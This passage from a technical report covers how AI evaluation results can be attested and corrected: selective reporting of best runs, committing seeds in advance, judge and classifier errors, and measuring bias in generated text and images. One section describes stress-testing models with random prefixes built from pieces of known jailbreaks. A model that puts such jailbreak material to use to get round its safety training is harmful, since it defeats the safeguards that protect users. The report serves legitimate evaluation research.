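A developer can use random sampling to raise a model's score without changing the model or breaking any rule of the test. Suppose the developer runs the 500-question test 20 times, with one answer per question, and publishes only the best result. The questions stay the same, so the scores vary only because the answers are sampled, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore be about 2.5 points too high on average, or 72.5% for a model whose true score on the test is 70%.

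| Runs to choose from | Average excess, 1 answer per prompt | Average excess, 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

The developer in this example could average the 20 runs it already has, which would give an estimate within 0.6 points of the true score 95% of the time.

Attestation does not prevent this, because each of the 20 runs happened as described and would produce valid evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a scheme in which a provider publishes test results with a proof that includes the hash of the weights. A provider could make 20 such proofs and publish only one.

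A developer gains nothing by rerunning a deterministic classifier, but can still pick the best of several training runs if training is random. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of this selection on 1,965 datasets using AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Choosing the best of 100 seeds raised AUC by 0.026 for random forests, which are trained with random choices, but did not raise it for logistic regression, which involved none.

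Developers of language models can also select among models and prompts. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. An attestation of the best version's score would have been valid, because the other 26 were different models with different hashes.

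Developers can select prompts without intending to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most of the models had published scores above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried before publishing a score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many versions a developer could have tried before a published lead loses statistical support. The number depends on how similar the versions are, since near-copies add little chance of a lucky score. One third-place model on the Open LLM Leaderboard had a statistically supported lead over the next model if its developer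 had tried one or two versions, but not if there had been three or more. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models, 391 lacked statistical support even if developers had not picked the best of several versions.

### Fixing the run before it starts

A program's random draws start from a number called the seed, and the same seed with exactly the same calculations gives the same answers. A developer who chooses the seed can try many in private and attest only the best. To prevent this, someone else has to supply the randomness after the developer has fixed everything else:

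1. The developer publishes a statement, S, with the hashes of the model, test set and evaluation program. S also gives all the settings, the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt.
2. The verifier then sends a random value, R. Alternatively, both sides use a value that a public source releases after S, such as NIST's randomness beacon.
3. The evaluation program calculates the seed as H(S, R), where H is the hash function.
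4. The program runs the test, and the attested record contains S, R, the score and a hash of the full log of answers.

Auditors already use this approach to choose samples. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), NIST's beacon project proposed the same way of calculating a seed, and election auditors fix a list of ballots before using public randomness to choose which to inspect. The evaluation program must use R for its draws. A challenge value like the one in PAL*M shows that the evidence is fresh, but a developer could request a new challenge for each of 20 runs.

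A developer could still publish 20 statements whose prompts differ only by a comma and report only the best result. The verifier therefore needs a public list of statements and should count a missing result against the developer. The list also has to show repeated attempts, because rounding may make a second run with the same seed differ slightly.

Fixing the number of runs in advance also prevents a developer from stopping as soon as it gets a good result. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) treats it as best practice. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance also advises evaluators to keep full logs and to label each run as debugging, development or final testing. Singh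 and colleagues proposed stricter rules for Chatbot Arena, which would permanently publish every submitted model's score and limit each company to testing a few private versions at once, for example three.

An attested system logs only the runs made inside it. A developer who has the weights and the questions can run the test elsewhere as often as it likes. If R comes later, the developer cannot learn from those private runs which draws the official run will make, but it can still learn which model version, prompt or temperature does best on these questions. The network therefore recommends that evaluators tune their settings on one set of questions and use a separate set for the final score. A verifier can enforce this by keeping the final questions secret until the developer has published S. In that case, S would contain only a hash of the questions.

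### What evaluators and developers report

Official guidance now covers most of these choices. In January 2026, NIST published a draft for public comment, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the international network issued its own document in July. The network asks evaluators to report temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and the company hosting the model, and to run several trials per question. ISED, Canada's industry department, makes similar recommendations in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, including confidence intervals for almost all results. In its example, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may not be better.

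Some researchers already report the two kinds of error separately. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives one figure for the error from random variation in the outputs on a fixed set of prompts, and another for the error from the choice of prompts. But Reuel and colleagues found that most published results omit even the temperature.

Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how the company tested its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores are pass@1 unless Google notes otherwise, and the model ran with "default sampling settings". Google averaged several trials on smaller tests to reduce variance, and it reports five runs for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Competitors' figures come from their own reports unless Google names another source, such as a public leaderboard or its own tests.

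An attested version of these results would have to include the sampling values actually used, because a company can change its defaults. It would also have to include a hash of the software around the model. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google used an internal version of its Antigravity agent software, so outsiders could not repeat the test exactly even with access to the same model.

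## Scoring free-form outputs

A free-form answer, such as a paragraph of medical advice, has no correct label to match, so a scorer has to turn it into a number. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a trained model or a person. The scorer's mistakes affect the final score, and collecting more prompts and answers does not remove them.

The table lists the main kinds of scorer, ordered from those that involve the least judgement to those that involve the most. The last column lists what a signed record must fingerprint, besides the outputs, for others to be able to check the score.

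| Scorer | How it produces a number | What to fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Extracts the final answer and compares it with a key | The key, the extraction rule and the treatment of unreadable answers |
| Unit tests | Run generated code and check its results | The tests, the software environment and the time limit |
| Text overlap | Counts word sequences shared with a reference text | The reference texts and the scoring code |
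| Embedding similarity | Compares numerical representations of the output and a reference text | The embedding model's weights, the reference texts and the formula |
| Trained classifier | Estimates the probability that a text is, say, toxic or a refusal | The weights and the threshold |
| Judge model | A language model grades the output by written instructions | The weights, prompt, grading criteria, decoding settings and the rule for reading the verdict |
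| People | Read and rate the output | The instructions, every rating and the rule for combining ratings |

### Rules and reference texts

Even exact-match scoring involves choices about how to extract answers and how to treat unreadable ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two search patterns to find the final letter in two models' worked answers, and left out responses that fitted neither pattern. Of 1,351 mathematics questions, 61 were excluded because neither model gave a readable answer in five attempts. Counting those questions as wrong would have lowered each model's score by roughly 3 points.

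Unit tests check what a program does, so two different programs can both pass. The tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. A newer version of a software library can make a correct program fail, so the record needs to include the environment as well as the tests.

Text-overlap scores need a reference text written by a person. The best known is BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation. It calculates the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

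BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "Patients with kidney disease should not take this medicine". An output that leaves out "not" scores 0.61 out of 1, although it gives the opposite advice. "People whose kidneys are damaged must avoid this drug" has the right meaning but scores 0, because it shares only the word "this" with the reference.

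Embedding similarity can give credit for the paraphrase, because "medicine" and "drug" have similar embeddings. It still needs a reference text, and a missing "not" may barely change the score. Open-ended questions often have no reference text, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives as a reason for using language models as judges.

### Classifiers, judges and people

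A trained classifier needs no reference text. It estimates the probability that an output has one attribute, such as toxicity in a comment or perceived gender in a generated image, and a threshold turns that probability into a yes or no. The record should include the code that applies the threshold, because a written description can be wrong. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the paper introducing RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of toxic text, defined a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code did not count that score as toxic.

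A judge model can grade a single answer or choose between two, using almost any criterion a person can write down. Grades for single answers are likely to shift more than choices between two answers when the judge model changes, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines a verdict as J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the output and C is the context that the judge receives with it. The record must therefore include C as well as a fingerprint of J. C includes the instructions, any reference answer, the order of the two answers in a comparison and any clue to which model wrote them. If the judge runs code or searches for sources before deciding, the record must also include the tools and their results.

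Judges can also give different verdicts on the same output, so Fiedler ran one judge, Mistral Large, five times on each test answer. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, was consistent enough to run once per answer.

Recording human ratings does not make them repeatable, because a human rater cannot be hashed as a scoring program can. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to score models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Extending the test to newer models also becomes harder as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

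### When the scorer is a remote service

Many evaluators score outputs with a classifier or judge that runs on another company's computers. A program in a TEE can sign the request and the returned verdict, but it cannot hash the scorer's weights because it has no access to them. The company can also change the weights without changing the service's name.

This happened with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used it to rescore the texts in RealToxicityPrompts, more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard, which was about six months old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

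Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody outside Google will be able to recompute a Perspective score, even with the original outputs.

The most complete remedy is to run a scorer with downloadable weights inside the TEE, next to the model under test. Alternatively, the company that hosts the scorer can attest its own service. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a weaker precaution for leaderboards, which is to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins. If those scores change, the scorer has changed and the older results need rescoring. The scorer may also change in ways that the fixed texts do not reveal.

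### How scoring errors bias a rate

A perfectly reproducible scorer can still be wrong. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful, and the scorer flags 18 of them. It also flags 3% of the 980 harmless ones, or about 29. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

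If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of the harmful answers and 3% of the harmless ones, it will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0474, or about 4.7%, of all answers. That is more than twice the true rate, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. Testing more answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

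true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same numbers, (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02, which recovers the 2%.

The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This scorer overstates true rates below about 23% and understates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates a model's accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%.

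The correction requires sensitivity and specificity, which evaluators estimate by having people label some of the outputs. When harms are rare, a small error in specificity greatly changes the corrected rate. If the true specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the same 4.7% would mean a harmful rate of 0.9%, and if it were 0.98, the rate would be 3.1%. Estimating a specificity of 0.97 to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 labelled harmless answers.

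Lee and colleagues derived a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from these human labels. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, intervals based on raw judge scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people's votes supplied the true win rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they examined, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed on this data was accurate enough to beat averaging the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge.

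### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

Agreement is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. The scorer in the example above agrees with the truth 97% of the time and still more than doubles the harmful rate. A scorer that never flagged anything would agree 98% of the time. Many studies therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

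kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0.52 for the example scorer and 0 for the one that flags nothing. Human annotators can also have high agreement but low kappa. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their score on a three-rater version of kappa was only 0.14 because the steps were nearly always present.

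At best, a judge can reasonably be expected to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, and some judges come close. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people each labelled 30 responses. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), kappas between the judges and the consensus of five experts were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts.

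Other judges do worse, and an average can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares the ratings of three LLM judges with human ratings of responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best single judge. The vote's kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

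Agreement between judges also does not show that they are right. In *NormasTCU* (2026), language models rated the relevance of search results in Brazilian Portuguese. Kappas between pairs of models were 0.63 to 0.91, but most kappas between a model and a person were 0.41 to 0.60. The models shared a tendency to rate more leniently than people, which a vote among them would not correct.

To correct a score for the judge's errors, a verifier needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on outputs like those in the test. Percentage agreement and kappa do not provide these rates.

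### When error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on the outputs being scored as on the ones people labelled. Suppose chatbots A and B both give harmful answers 2% of the time, but B often explains dangers in detail, so the scorer wrongly flags 5% of its harmless answers, a higher rate than for A. The observed rate for B is 6.7%. Correcting it with the error rates measured on A gives 4.3%, so B looks more than twice as harmful as A. Comparisons between groups of people can be distorted in the same way if a toxicity classifier raises more false alarms on one group's dialect.

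Fiedler found that the share of correct responses a judge accepts can vary widely depending on which model wrote them. The judges saw a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without its final letter, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Their decisions were checked against the answer key. On biology questions, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of correct responses from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3 12B.

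| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error worse because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 for this judge on Qwen's responses and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies every mistake in the estimated error rates. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

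A check for differing error rates can also miss the problem. On mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and say whether they measured the error rates separately. This matters especially for attestation, because a developer that trains a model to score well with a known judge may also raise the share of bad answers that the judge accepts. Error rates measured on an older model would not reflect this increase.

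### Combining human labels with machine scores

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with machine scores for a large set of outputs, then subtract the average error that people find in a small, randomly chosen set:

estimate = average machine score − average of (machine score − human score) on the labelled outputs

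Suppose the scorer flags 4.7% of 100,000 answers. People label another 1,000 and find that 2.0% are harmful, while the scorer flags 4.7% of those too. The scorer therefore overestimates the rate by 2.7 points on the labeled answers, and subtracting this error from the 4.7% for the full set gives an estimate of 2.0%. The method does not require estimates of the scorer's sensitivity or specificity, and it works with grades as well as yes-or-no labels.

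Prediction-powered inference does not always help. In this example, the 95% margin of error is 0.9 points with the 1,000 human labels alone and 1.1 points with prediction-powered inference, because the scorer's false alarms add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the machine scores by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The best weight here is about 0.37, which reduces the margin to 0.7 points, the same precision as about 1,500 human labels alone.

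Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings they measured in practice were even smaller. Developers of the most capable models are the most likely to meet this limit, since they may have no better model to use as a judge.

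In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of human-rated machine translations. When they compared translation systems using a judge model alone, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings brought this close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone. On English-to-German translations, the best automatic score would save 15.5% of the human ratings. BERTScore, which uses embeddings, would save 3.3%, and BLEU 1.3%.

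Very small labelled samples remain risky. In simulations with 20 labels, the standard test found a difference between two equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ estimated that Gemma led by 14.9 points. It was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. PPI++ also needs new human labels for every model, whereas evaluators can reuse a judge's sensitivity and specificity if those stay the same.

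Prediction-powered inference also depends on how evaluators choose which outputs people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions assume the choice does not depend on earlier results. A developer could cheat by sending people only the outputs where it expects them to agree with the judge. As with seeds, the verifier can prevent this by supplying the random value that picks the sample only after the developer has published a hash of the outputs.

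### What a signed judge score proves

A valid attestation of the 4.7% figure proves that this scorer, with this prompt and these settings, flagged that share of the outputs, but not that the flagged outputs were harmful.

If the developer adds the human labels and the correction program to the signed record, the verifier can confirm that the corrected figure of 2% follows from those labels. The signature cannot show that the raters read the answers carefully or understood the subject. A verifier who doubts the raters can hire other people to label a random sample of the same outputs, which requires access to those outputs but not to the model.

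## Measuring bias in generated text and images

Demographic parity, a well-known fairness measure for classifiers, compares how often a model approves people from two groups. Calculating it requires a decision and a group label for every case. A chatbot that drafts a cover letter makes no decision that an auditor could count, and it often has no information about who the user is. When a model generates a picture of a doctor, there is no applicant whose group could be labeled.

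Researchers use several substitutes. They count the groups that appear in the output, or change a name in the prompt and compare the answers for stereotypes or differences in quality. They also restrict the model to yes-or-no answers so that they can apply the formulas used for classifiers. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Who appears in generated images

For images, the usual definition of fairness is equal representation: a generator should depict women and men equally often. Let y₁ to y_n be the generated images and g an attribute classifier, a model that labels the perceived gender of each face. Then

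share of women = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(y_i) = woman]

representation gap = |share of women − 0.5|

The group label now describes the output, so the measurement requires no information about the user. But g assigns the labels, and some of its labels are wrong.

Earlier work assumed that an accurate classifier's mistakes were negligible. To check this, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, 2023) paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of the face generators StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts. They then ran classifiers on 30 batches of 400 images and compared the results with the human labels.

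Human labelers identified 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy estimated the share at 61.0%, and another with 86% accuracy estimated it at 53.2%, which makes a clearly unbalanced generator look almost fair. Both classifiers mistook women for men more often than the reverse, so the errors did not cancel. The better classifier's 95% interval, 60.2% to 61.8%, did not include the true share.

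The remedy that Teo and colleagues proposed, CLEAM, uses the same formula as the correction for scorer errors in disease screening. The better classifier recognised 94.7% of women and mistook 1.7% of men for women, so the corrected share is

(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638

The weaker classifier's corrected figure was 63.6%. Reported relative improvements from three earlier methods for making generators fairer ranged from 0.3% to 2.4%. The smallest relative error that Teo and colleagues found for the two face generators was 5%, so those improvements may not have been real.

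The wording of the prompt affected the result even more than the choice of classifier. With the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the faces Stable Diffusion generated were women's. Replacing "an individual" with "a person" raised the share to 54.8%.

These generators are now several years old, and the shares measured for them don't apply to other generators. The correction works for any generator if the classifier's error rates on its images match those measured on real photographs. Choosing 50% as the target is separate from measuring the share. For the prompt "a nurse", some people would want equal numbers of women and men, and others would want the actual share of women in nursing. An attestation can record the measured share and let readers choose the target.

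### One prompt, two names

Researchers usually measure bias in a chatbot's answers by changing the prompt and keeping everything else fixed. Social scientists have long done this with people. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly black-sounding names.

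The general formula is

effect = average over x of [S(x, A) − S(x, B)]

where S(x, A) is the average score of the model's answers to prompt x when the prompt carries a name or word associated with group A. The score can be a quality grade, or 1 for a certain kind of answer and 0 for any other.

Because answers are random, the comparison has to cover many of them. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, give the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for "ECE" projects. The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving Mary the education projects and John the engineering ones looks like a harmful stereotype, but it could also be chance. They therefore subtract the pairs that go the other way:

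net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

The table compares two imaginary chatbots on this one prompt.

| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mary gets engineering projects | 50% | 40% |
| John gets engineering projects | 50% | 60% |
| Pairs in which the answers differ | 50% | 52% |
| Stereotyped pairs | 25% | 36% |
| Reversed pairs | 25% | 16% |
| Net rate | 0 | 20 points |

Chatbot 1 ignores the name, but if fairness means that both users get the same kind of answer, it fails half the time. That is about as often as chatbot 2, which does treat the users differently. By the net rate, only chatbot 1 is perfectly fair. When there are two kinds of answer, the net rate equals the demographic parity gap, which for chatbot 2 is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.

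Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the net rate. A chatbot that steers Mary away from engineering on half of the prompts, and John away from it on the other half, would have an overall net rate of zero. Reporting results separately for each type of task reduces this problem.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used the net rate to study "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had looked at fairness towards people a model evaluates, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers could replay the first message of a real chat under a different name. They did this with 1.1 million messages, covering 66 common tasks and six models.

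GPT-4o judged each pair of answers without the names. It decided whether giving one answer to a man and the other to a woman would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would have to go to whom. In an earlier version, GPT-4o was told who had received each answer. It then labeled nearly any difference harmful, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups.

On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the five newer models. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user wrote. A record of the test must therefore include how the model received the name.

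Eloundou and colleagues also looked for gaps in quality of service. The judge graded answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and the scores showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race. But the test changed only the user's name, so it would miss any gaps that arise because real groups of users write differently or ask about different things. The paper cites earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as less educated or less proficient in English.

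The gender results are more reliable than the racial ones. For gender, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with people's average ratings. For comparisons with White-sounding names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian-sounding names, 0.67 for Black-sounding names and 0.34 for Hispanic-sounding names.

OpenAI added internal evaluations because of the study and has since replaced all six models. Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures because the chats are private. Attestation would suit this kind of study, since a signed record could tie the net rate to a fixed set of chats without revealing them.

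### A baseline for changes in wording

Changing a word in a prompt may change a model's output for reasons unrelated to gender or race. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the answers changed 14.1% of the time.

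The difference is not statistically significant, but a gender effect is still possible. If the two rates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 points. Counting changes also ignores their direction, as in the example of the two imaginary chatbots. Swapping gender could change as many answers as rewording does, but shift them consistently one way while rewording shifts them in no consistent direction.

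Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a study that reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. When they used rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The same approach found a clear gender bias, in a consistent direction, when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The most informative tests used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, because counting changed answers misses shifts such as a fall from 95% to 85%, which leaves the chosen answer the same.

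### Certificates for a range of prompts

A fixed list of prompt pairs covers only those pairs. LLMCert-B, the method in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), estimates how often a model gives unbiased answers across a whole distribution of prompts:

1. The auditor takes two prompts that differ only in a group word, on a subject where the group should not matter.
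2. A program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of both prompts.
3. The model answers both, and a bias detector labels the pair of answers biased or unbiased.
4. After 50 draws, the program calculates a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased pair.

The table shows averages for 250 pairs of prompts about men and women in various professions. Some prefixes were random tokens, and others mixed pieces of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The interval is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which remains valid for small samples.

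| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Certified range with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80% to 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44% to 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 22% to 42% |

All four looked almost perfect on the plain prompts. With 50 pairs, the lower bound is only 93% even if every pair is unbiased, so Claude's result is close to the best possible.

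These ranges guarantee less than the word "certificate" suggests. They bound how often the detector finds no bias, but the detector matched human judgement in only 76% of cases and counted refusals as unbiased. Each draw also compares only one answer per group, so chance differences can count as bias. The ranges describe behaviour under attack, since few ordinary users begin a question with scrambled jailbreaks.

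The models in the table are now old, but the method has a successor in *Lumos* (2025), a general language for writing such specifications. Lumos expresses the LLMCert-B test as a short program that draws a prefix, queries the model twice and calls a judge. This suits attestation because a hash of the program fixes the whole distribution of prompts.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

The simplest way to measure bias in a generative model is to force a decision, either by asking a yes-or-no question or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she" as the next word. As with multiple-choice tests, the result may not predict what the model writes when someone asks for a story.

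Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bias in Language Models* with 40 occupations and seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. The short tests used next-word probabilities after phrases such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, 30 or 64 times per occupation. A program counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

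Let m be the share of texts about men for a given occupation and f the share about women. Let s be the share that match the occupation's majority gender and a the share that do not. The three metrics are averages over occupations:

skew = average of (m − f)

neutrality = average of |m − f|

stereotype = average of (s − a)

These measures can also give conflicting results. If every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man, skew is 0, while neutrality and stereotype are both at their maximum of 1.

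Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three short tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected from picking a model at random. Results also differed among the realistic tasks. In the final 2025 version of the paper, Lum and colleagues report no significant correlation between standard bias metrics and those for longer texts.

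The study covered one kind of bias in now-outdated models, and newer models could behave more consistently. Until someone shows that they do, a forced-choice score is evidence only of how a model answers forced-choice questions.

### Audits with few queries

Forced decisions and scores are still the right measure when a company actually uses a language model to make them, for example to flag hateful comments or rank job applicants. An outside auditor then has to pay for every query. BAFA, which Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) describe in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduces the number needed. It estimates the gap

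ΔAUC = AUC(group 0) − AUC(group 1)

where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a hateful comment, above a random negative one.

BAFA trains small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far. It looks for one model with the largest possible gap and another with the smallest, and treats the true gap as lying between those two values. It then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most.

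On a deliberately biased hate-speech classifier, BAFA needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while sampling evenly across groups needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1 mini predicted occupations from biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and even sampling needed 1,748. The true gap in that test was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

The intervals contained the true gap in over 95% of cases for the hate-speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1 mini, which the small imitations resemble less. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the intervals as a guarantee when the resemblance is weak. A developer that attests its own model has less use for BAFA, because it can run the model on all 50,000 or so texts and sign the exact gap.

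### Audits shared among several auditors

Hospitals or employers may each hold a few realistic but confidential test cases. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, show how they can audit a language model together without sharing those cases. The model has to give yes-or-no decisions. Auditor i reports four counts: A_i queries about group A, of which a_i got a positive decision, and B_i and b_i for group B. The joint estimate is

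parity gap = Σa_i / ΣA_i − Σb_i / ΣB_i

Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different result from calculating the gap across all their cases. Suppose one auditor has 100 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and the model approves 80% of each group. A second auditor has 10 cases from A and 100 from B, and the model approves 20% of each. Both auditors find a gap of zero, so the average is zero, but the gap across all 220 cases is 49 points.

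The weakness is that nobody can check the auditors' counts. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors examined a model that flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 points more often than comments about Christians. Two dishonest auditors who invented their counts were enough to make the model pass as fair.

The proposed system, Auditopus, spreads the audit over many rounds with a fixed number of queries in each. Honest auditors draw from the same cases every time, so their counts stay consistent. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its counts to cancel everyone else's, and the other auditors give less weight to any of its reports that do not fit its earlier ones. This cut the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of auditors were dishonest, no model that was very or moderately unfair passed, though results for nearly fair models were less secure.

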